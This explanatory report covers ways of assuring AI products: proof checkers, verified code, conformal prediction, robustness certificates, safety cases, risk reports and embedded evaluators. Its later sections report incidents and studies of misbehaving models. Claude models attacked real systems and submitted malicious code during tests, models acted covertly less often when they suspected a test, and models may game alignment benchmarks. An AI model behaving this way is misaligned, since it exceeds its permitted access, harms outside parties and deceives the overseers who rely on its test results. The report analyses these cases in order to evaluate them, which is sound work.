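The checker itself can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The proof was false, but the Lean kernel accepted it because of a bug, as did an outdated version of a second checker called nanoda. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) is sceptical about second checkers in general, since its author knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the first had missed. Lean's creator, de Moura, replies in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026)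 that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each checker, and that the nanoda bug had been fixed a week before anyone reported the kernel bug.

Lean's developers have since added a stronger safeguard, a checker called con-leche that comes with a proof of its own consistency (De Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote both under close human supervision. The proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another programming language, guards against those bugs. Both checkers accepted the Riemann proof. A buyer of checked proofs can now trust the checking about as much as any software, and has more reason to worry about the statement that was proved.

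Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, shows how easily a Lean statement can be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, and the post gives a short Lean version that looks right but allows zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of it, but if a mistake instead made a statement too easy to prove, Lean would accept the proof and the reader might not notice. The post also looks at 290 AI-written papers that OpenAI released with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

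A checked proof also does not guarantee that the accompanying text is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof published alongside it. The Lean theorem still stands, but Lean's check does not cover the written argument.

### Verified code

The same method works for software. In formal verification, a computer checks a proof that a program meets a formal specification for every possible input. This used to be too expensive for most products, but AI has cut the cost sharply. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic's models produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem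 in 11 days. Philipp compared two versions of an encryption program. A junior developer took about six weeks to write one and prove it free of certain errors, while supervising the AI agents that produced the other took about six hours. Philipp treats this single comparison as a rough guide.

Philipp's agents wrote a collection of security software, and the prover confirmed all 49,280 points it had to check. This showed that a few of the programs computed the right result, but for most it showed only that they would not crash or read the wrong part of memory.

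The part of the collection that handles secure connections between computers had to combine four values in a fixed order to make each encryption key. The agent swapped two of them. Every proof still passed because nobody had specified the order, and testing revealed the error only when the program tried to exchange an encrypted message with standard software.

"Verified" can mean even less than this. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used an existing method to have Claude Opus 4.7 solve simple programming problems in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs didn't state what the result should be, so the verifier had confirmed little more than that they were well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% referred to a separate specification. The researchers blame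 the way people report such results, since the method had never required programs to specify what they should compute.

Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every program to refer to a specification, but 11.5% of the verified programs in one test and 14.8% in another still failed hidden checks. In their example of how this can happen, a program that should return the largest number in a list returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, and passes because the specification requires only that the result is not negative.

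Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the difference between what a user wants and what a program does the "intent gap". Letting an AI agent write its own specification does not seem to close it. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tested agents on real software bugs, agents that wrote their own specification did no better than agents without one. Giving agents a correct specification raised their success rate from 85.0% to 95.1%. Customers who buy verified code should therefore spend their time on the specification, and can leave the proof to the checker. They should also ask what the proof covers. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study of online banking, the proofs cover the specification but do not show that the AI-written code follows it.

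This method suits the invoice customer's payment rules well, because they fit on one page and a finance manager can judge whether they are right. It doesn't suit reading the invoices, because nobody can formally specify which marks on a smudged scan make a 3.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a mathematical method that gives a weaker guarantee for the readings themselves. The service returns a set of possible totals instead of one, and the set contains the correct total at a promised rate. The method still needs a sample, but its guarantee doesn't depend on how the model works or how good it is.

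The vendor first needs a score for how badly a possible total fits the scan. It could use one minus the probability that the model gives that total. It then takes N calibration invoices whose correct totals people have already established, and computes the score of the correct total on each. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard rule. If α is the permitted miss rate, the threshold is the k-th smallest of the scores, where

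k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number

With 499 calibration invoices and a miss rate of 2%, k is 500 × 0.98, so the threshold is the 490th smallest score. For each new invoice, the service returns every total that scores no higher than the threshold. The guarantee is:

P(the set contains the correct total) ≥ 1 − α = 98%

If the new invoice comes from the same source as the 499 old ones, the score of its correct total is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (lowest) to 500. The set contains the correct total if that rank is 490 or lower, which has a probability of 490 in 500, or 98%. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) adds an upper limit on this probability, here 98.2%, so the sets are not much more conservative than they need to be.

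This method fits the invoice contract. When the set contains exactly one total, the service returns it, and otherwise it passes the invoice to a clerk. The service can return a wrong total only when the set omits the correct one, so wrong answers should make up at most 2% of all invoices. But the method cannot improve a poor model. If the model's uncertainty puts two or more totals in 30% of the sets, the 98% guarantee still holds, but the service declines at least 30% of invoices, far above the contract's 4% limit.

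The 98% is an average over all the calibration samples the vendor might have drawn. The true miss rate will be higher than 2% for a little under half of those samples. A customer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, as in an acceptance test, can ask the vendor to use the 495th smallest score instead, which will send more invoices to the clerk.

The guaranteed miss rate is also an average over invoices. If the sets miss 1% of clean scans and 11% of smudged ones, and a tenth of the scans are smudged, the overall miss rate is 2%. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that no method can give an exact guarantee for each individual input from a finite sample without strong assumptions. A vendor can still give guarantees for groups it can identify in advance. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) explains that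 calibrating separately within each class gives a guarantee for each one. At a 2% miss rate, each group needs at least 49 calibration invoices, because with fewer the required rank exceeds the number of scores.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that new cases resemble the calibration cases, which statisticians call exchangeability. If a group of new suppliers starts sending handwritten invoices, the guarantee no longer applies, and the method does not detect the change. The vendor can also invalidate the guarantee by tidying the calibration sample. A salesperson might want to remove the cases that the model got wrong, but *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* warns against this.

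Researchers have adapted the method to longer texts, which have too many acceptable answers to list. The software splits an answer into factual claims, gives each one a risk score, and deletes those above a calibrated threshold. The shortened answer is more likely to be free of false claims, but it may also have lost some true ones. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction* tested this kind of filter on questions about inventions and landmarks. The usual version reached the promised rate for the two topics combined but not for each one separately. A version that adjusts the threshold to the question came close to that rate for both.

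### Certified robustness

A certificate of robustness guarantees that small changes to an input will not change the model's answer. The main technique is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for images in 2019. The software makes many copies of a scan, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no change to the original scan within a certain distance can alter it. In the simplest form, the distance is

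R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the winning answer's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

If each pixel is measured from 0 for white to 1 for black, σ is 0.25 and the winning share is 99%, then R is about 0.58. The distance between two scans is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in their pixels, so a smudge that turns 50 white pixels black is a change of about 7.1, roughly twelve times R. Tilting the page slightly would also change far too many pixels for the certificate to cover. The certificate covers faint changes that a person might not see. An attacker might make such changes on purpose, but they are not what usually goes wrong with invoices.

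The answer can also be stable but wrong. If the model outputs $1,840 for nearly all noisy copies of an invoice for $1,340, the software certifies $1,840. Each certificate also applies to only one input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes research on looser guarantees that hold on average over many inputs.

Certificates also take a lot of computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that each certificate typically requires tens of thousands of runs of the model. At 10,000 runs per invoice, certifying 50,000 invoices a month would take 500 million runs. The paper's method reduces the computation almost tenfold for image models, but few businesses would pay for even that much to read invoices.

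Language models are harder to certify because nobody can add a little noise to a word. Researchers instead blank out or replace some words, and the certificate covers a limited number of such changes. *CluCERT* (2025) aims to reduce the computation required and extend the range of changes covered, partly by filtering the text first. Progress has been slower on models that take images as input and produce text, which the invoice service probably uses. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that certification suits single components, such as the part that processes the image, but remains difficult for the whole system through to the written answer. For now, a vendor that advertises "certified robustness" for such a product should have to name the component and the size of the change that the certificate covers.

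### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal extends mathematical guarantees to what an AI system does in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows, by a proof or comparable evidence, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

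For an AI system that switches power lines on and off, the world model would describe how electricity flows and how lines heat up. The specification might allow at most a one-in-a-million chance per year that any line overheats. The verifier would have to prove that the system stays within that limit in every situation the world model allows. If the world model left out ice, an iced-up line could still fail even though the proof was valid.

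Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that accurate data about the world are hard to get. Dickson therefore doubts that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against major threats from AI. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around", because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people asked directly what could go wrong.

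*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the original paper, treats these two as the most substantial criticisms. Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer them in the original paper. They ask for a model of the world detailed enough for the specification and the intended use, not a complete one, and want it to err on the side of caution where possible. The engineers of the power grid could assume the worst recorded ice on every line all winter. The guarantee would then hold despite considerable uncertainty about the weather, though the system would waste some capacity. Supporters also argue that AI will strengthen attackers so much that testing against known attacks won't be enough, and that it will make proofs far easier to write.

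Both predictions about AI have held up fairly well, but the programme has moved away from its original aim. The largest effort of this kind is Safeguarded AI, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds and Dalrymple first directed. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could control important physical systems under mathematical guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI, because general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the needed skills anyway. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect systems such as power grids and water supplies.

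*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, moves £18 million from the cancelled work to tools for modelling and proof, starting with cybersecurity. It also concedes that governments are now less likely to agree soon on requiring such guarantees for powerful AI. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because it largely avoids the critics' objection. The world model for a firewall consists mostly of the rules of a programming language and a network, which people wrote down themselves. An earlier American military programme also showed that formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, could hold up against skilled attackers, even aboard a piloted helicopter.

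Learned perception remains much harder. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists guaranteed safety among the field's research goals, proposes turning some of what a model has learned into verified code. It offers the analogy of a physicist who can write a program to steer a rocket but not one to recognise their own mother. Reading a smudged total is a modest example of the same difficulty as recognising a face, and nothing in ARIA's plan is likely to change that soon.

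Ammann raises another practical problem, which is how a buyer of verified software can know that the proof is about the system they are buying. The simplest answer is for the vendor to supply the specification, source code and proof together, so that the customer can run the checker and build the product from the same files. Vendors that want to keep their code secret can't do this, and ARIA's list of problems that still need work includes proofs that outsiders can check without seeing the code.

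## Assurance against rare and severe failures

Some failures would do so much harm that a customer needs them to be almost impossible, and no affordable test can show that they are. Showing that an system makes at most one ruinous payment per million invoices would require about three million invoices with no such payment. The payment service handles 50,000 invoices a month, so the test would take five years, and having clerks check every result at $2 each would cost $6 million.

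### How long a test would have to run

Engineers met this problem in conventional software decades ago. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, such as a flight. If failures arrive at a constant rate, then

mean time to failure = 10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

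One copy of the system would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before it failed. Running 10,000 copies at the same time would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the test enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

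Another approach is to have separate teams write versions of the same software and take a majority vote of the outputs. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 runs, and the failures are independent, both fail together only once in ten billion runs. But different teams may make errors on the same difficult cases, and Butler and Finelli point out that showing the failures are independent at such low rates would take as much testing as showing the low failure rate directly.

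Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a clean record allows someone to predict. For an observer who starts out regarding all failure rates as equally plausible, a program that has run for T hours without failing has this chance of running for another t hours:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = T / (T + t)

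After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is therefore only 50%. Raising that chance to 99.9% takes 999,000 hours without a failure. The program may be far more reliable than this, but its test record isn't enough evidence to establish that.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that can be tested much faster than they receive real inputs. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the one-in-a-billion standard in about 16 days. Developers of language models can also run test cases much faster than customers supply real ones, so they can collect enormous numbers of results, but they still have to decide which results resemble actual use.

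Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much a failure rate depends on which transcripts are counted. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests, because a configuration error had connected the tests to the open internet. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them from tests and training, and found no other case as severe, which gives a rate of one incident per 120 million transcripts. Its first search covered only the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during such a test, and found three incidents, or one per 47,000. The second rate is more than 2,500 times the first, and neither is the rate for a customer who deliberately connects the model to the internet.

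### DO-178C

Aviation regulators dealt with the problem by controlling how companies develop software, without asking them to measure its failure rate. The main standard, DO-178C (2011), offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that the available methods did not "provide results in which confidence can be placed". By contrast, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing even for its most critical software, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

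Under DO-178C, developers classify software by the harm its failure could cause. They must meet 71 objectives for Level A software, whose failure could bring down the aircraft, and 26 for Level D software, whose failure would have a minor effect.

Many of the objectives concern traceability. If a requirement is that an alarm must sound when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, the developers have to show which lines of code carry this out and which tests check them. They also have to trace the code back to the requirements, so that a reviewer can check what any line is for. For the most critical software, someone other than the author must do much of the checking.

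Level A also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. The alarm needs at least three tests. It should sound in the first, with the aircraft low and its wheels up. It should not sound in the other two, one with the aircraft low and its wheels down, and one with the aircraft high and its wheels up. This testing is very expensive, and researchers have had trouble showing that it is worth the cost.

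Airliners have a good safety record, but nobody can say how much of it comes from the standard. The process also can't make up for a bad requirement. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software behaved broadly as its requirements specified when it pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

### What carries over to learned models

Much of the software in an AI product is conventional, and DO-178C's methods suit it well. The developers of a payment service can trace each payment limit to the code that enforces it and have a second engineer check the work. Independent review, version control and records of every problem also work for the model.

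Developers cannot trace a learned model's requirements to specific lines of code, because the model has no written rule for a task such as reading a smudged 3. Coverage tests are also much less informative. The program that runs a neural network consists largely of multiplication and addition, so a few inputs can exercise every line while revealing almost nothing about what the model has learned.

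The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to replace part of this with what it calls learning assurance. Under its 2024 guidance, developers define the conditions in which the model will operate, then show that the training and test data cover them. They must also check that the model works on data it was not trained on, and that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one they trained. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI. In its 2024 roadmap, the American regulator, the FAA, distinguishes models that have stopped learning from those that keep learning in service, and favours starting with uses where a failure would do little harm.

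In effect, EASA traces requirements to data instead of code. A vendor of invoice software could do the same by listing faded receipts among the operating conditions and showing how many it used in training and testing. This would be much harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody can list all the conditions in which people will use it. Even for a narrow product, good data make failures less likely but can't show that they happen less than once in a billion hours.

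### A small safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommended a similar approach for software. The approach starts with an explicit claim, because no system is dependable "in all respects and under all conditions".

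For the payment service, the main claim might be that no fault in the model can make the service pay out more than $100,000 in a day. The argument is that this claim must be true if three smaller claims are true.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment goes through the program that checks it | Only that program has the bank password | A second copy of the password in an old script |
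| The program stops paying once the day's total reaches $100,000 | A computer-checked proof, and tests with invented payments | Two payments at the same instant that together exceed the limit |
| The model cannot change the program | A hired security tester tried for a week and failed | A maintenance tool that lets the model edit files |

Writing this down exposes a gap in the rules from the earlier example. They allowed up to $20,000 a day to any one supplier and required a clerk's approval only for payments above $5,000. If the customer has 300 approved suppliers, a faulty model could send each of them four payments of $5,000, a total of $6 million in a day, without a clerk's approval. The second claim is false until the vendor adds a limit on the daily total. A test of ordinary invoices would probably never have revealed the gap.

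The three claims also rest on different kinds of evidence. The proof covers every possible payment, but the test shows only that one person could not break in within a week.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Developers of the most capable models have begun to write something close to a safety case for much vaguer dangers. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models might act on their own against their developers' intentions (misalignment) and so contribute to a later catastrophe. They judged this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) the same day, drawing on unredacted drafts.

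Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is far more elaborate. Its section on misalignment contains eight numbered claims, several with numbered sub-claims. Claim 1 is that the models are probably not hiding any strong abilities. Claim 3 is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and is unknown to Anthropic. Other claims cover misalignment that appears only in particular situations, and whether safeguards would limit the harm.

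Anthropic gives four arguments for Claim 3, based on experience with earlier models, experiments in which it designed training to go wrong, the way it trained these models, and direct tests of their behaviour. It concludes from each argument alone only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but from all four together that it is "very unlikely".

That step is reasonable if the arguments would fail for different reasons. If each of the four has an independent one-in-ten chance of missing a badly misaligned model, all four will miss it once in 10,000 cases. If a single cause defeats all four, such as a model that hides its aims well, they will all miss it about once in ten. Butler and Finelli's objection to voting among several versions of a program also applies here and is just as hard to answer by testing.

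In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a post on the wider field, Cotra (2026) objects that companies don't make structured, standardised claims that outsiders can clearly confirm or refute. Anthropic's numbered claims provide some of this structure, because a critic can dispute Claim 3 without disputing the whole document. But no agreed measurement would show that "somewhat unlikely" was wrong. Cotra also notes that a model may do well on alignment benchmarks because its training taught it to game them. The payment service's safety case is easier to judge, since everyone can agree on whether $100,001 left the account.

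### What METR concluded

Twice in 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence and agreed with its conclusion, but did not accept that the evidence was sufficient. In May, METR (2026) examined an earlier claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The evidence included an internal survey about how staff used the model, which METR considered too small and too coarse in its questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

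In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* gave METR's best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

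A conclusion that rests on limited capability has to be renewed for each new model. It may not last long, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. An argument from safeguards could still hold for a more capable model, at least for a while, but METR found that argument weaker. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring worked less well than the public evidence suggested.

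The October review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but not check the underlying records. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

### Models that recognise tests

Even millions of test cases can mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects a possible test. Anthropic saw signs of this in its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, and its August report lists the problem as a limitation of its case.

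*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study by the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, showed that tests can make a model look safer than it is. The researchers were testing training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers varied this belief, models acted covertly less often if they thought they were being tested and more often if they did not.

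For example, suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 0.1% of cases when it thinks it is in a test and in 2% when it thinks the situation is real. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the measured rate will be

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

If the model never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate in use is 2%, about seven times the test estimate of 0.29%. A larger sample makes that estimate more precise, but it stays close to 0.29%.

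A model can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, people had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and it attacked real systems. This mistake does not explain every such attack, though. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

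Records of ordinary use mostly avoid the problem of a model recognizing that it is being tested, but outsiders can rarely see the records. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this problem as one of three reasons why checking a finished model shortly before release is not enough. The others are that a model may do harm inside the company long before its release, and that the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

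### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies moved in that direction in autumn 2026, on different terms. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

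Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that such details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore learn what METR concluded and how much of the evidence is missing, but they can't check most of the reasoning.

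Giving outsiders access can reveal problems before those outsiders publish anything. Anthropic's first search for the cybersecurity incidents missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic found the transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

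Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will examine whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them, whether tests can elicit this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower task, in which Transluce staff spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

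Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than he promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this.

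| Arrangement | Access | Publication | What the assessors can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions | Whether internal evidence supports Anthropic's claims about risk |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, on four agreed questions | Public reports and an account of their limits; OpenAI can redact and request delays | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would notice |
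| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site | Public report; OpenAI can redact and request delays | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests measure what they should |

The access at Anthropic is broader, which matters because an assessor with a fixed list of questions may miss a problem nobody thought to list. A narrow scope also has some advantages. Transluce's readers will know exactly what it examined, whereas six people can examine only a small part of a large company, however much access they have. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a related point about the METR team, saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

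Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. The last objection is the hardest to answer. METR's criticism of the August report suggests that its judgement is independent enough, but METR can't order Anthropic to change anything, whereas a government examiner can order a bank to make changes.

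Evaluators' financial interests and funding are a further difficulty. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Yet its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a second evaluator whose main business includes helping companies adopt AI. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that such work has no settled funding method and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report.

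### Auditors under the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 29, 2026, extends outside checks to more companies. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31.

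Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors' deadline. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against existing accounting rules, but until the new standards appear, the clearest thing an outsider can verify under the accord is that a company has hired an auditor. OpenAI says its pilot meets its commitments under the accord, which Mowshowitz considers plausible, so the accord evidently requires less than employee-level access.

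Future audits will be more useful to ordinary customers if they cover the products those customers buy. METR and Apollo look for catastrophic risks at the model companies, so their reports won't show whether an invoice vendor left a bank password in an old script. A customer can ask for a smaller version of the same arrangement, in which a security tester it chooses inspects the payment system and reports to the customer without needing the vendor's approval.

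## Model updates, retirement and undetected changes

An acceptance test or security inspection describes the product on the day it is done. A customer that installs a conventional program on its own machines keeps the tested version until it decides to replace it. But the invoice customer sends its scans to a service that the vendor can change overnight, and the vendor probably relies on a model company that can change the model just as quickly.

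### Four causes of drift

Drift is a change in measured performance over time. It has four main causes, and naming a fixed model version in the contract prevents only some of them.

| What changes | Example | Does a fixed model version prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The vendor switches to a newer model | Yes, until the model company retires the old one |
| Instructions, settings or filters around the model | A new instruction tells the model to keep its answers short | Only if the contract fixes those too |
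| The serving system | A bug corrupts some answers, or the operator cuts costs by storing the model's numbers with fewer digits | No |
| The inputs | New suppliers send handwritten invoices | No |

A customer can distinguish changed inputs from other causes of rising errors by keeping a set of old invoices whose correct totals it knows. Suppose it saves 2,000 invoices that clerks have already checked and sends them through the service again every month. At 40 cents an invoice, each run costs $800 in fees and takes almost no clerk time. If errors rise only on new invoices, the inputs have probably changed, but if they rise on the saved ones too, the service probably has. Identical requests can get different answers, so the customer should run the set twice at the start to measure the normal variation.

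The saved set can't show whether the model, its instructions or the serving system caused a change in output. Only the vendor knows that, so the contract should require a dated log of changes to all three.

### Snapshots and retirement dates

A snapshot is a fixed, named version of a model that customers can keep calling, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Model companies retire snapshots after a while, and requests to a retired one fail. OpenAI and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* set these minimum notice periods in late 2026:

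| Models | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | Six months | GPT-5: June 11 to December 11, 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image generation | Three months | gpt-image-2: November 10, 2026 to February 10, 2027 |
| OpenAI, previews | Much shorter, such as two weeks | gpt-5.5-cyber-preview: November 5, 2026 to February 1, 2027 |
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: September 30 to November 30, 2026 |

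Anthropic also publishes an earliest expected retirement date for each active model, generally a year after launch. In an apparently older version of its *Model Deprecations* page, Anthropic promised at least six months' notice. Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service follow those companies' schedules instead.

OpenAI allows itself shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. On October 14, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on January 14. Its page gives no reason. Both look like generally available models, which should have had six months' notice. A developer complained on OpenAI's forum of a shutdown "without required notice". Because the notice periods appear in OpenAI's developer documentation, a customer could try to claim under the documentation warranty, but it would have to show that a rule about retiring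 models describes how the service performs. The customer's loss would mostly be the cost of switching models in a hurry.

People who use the ChatGPT app get less notice. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from the app on February 13 but keep it available for the time being through the API, the interface developers use to call the model from their own programs.

The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. In early August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed gpt-5.6-sol as the replacement for GPT-5, but by November it listed gpt-6.1-sol. A customer that tested promptly may therefore have tested a model that OpenAI later stopped recommending. OpenAI also planned to close its Evals platform, where developers could run such tests, on November 30, so customers have good reason to keep saved invoices and test scripts on their own systems.

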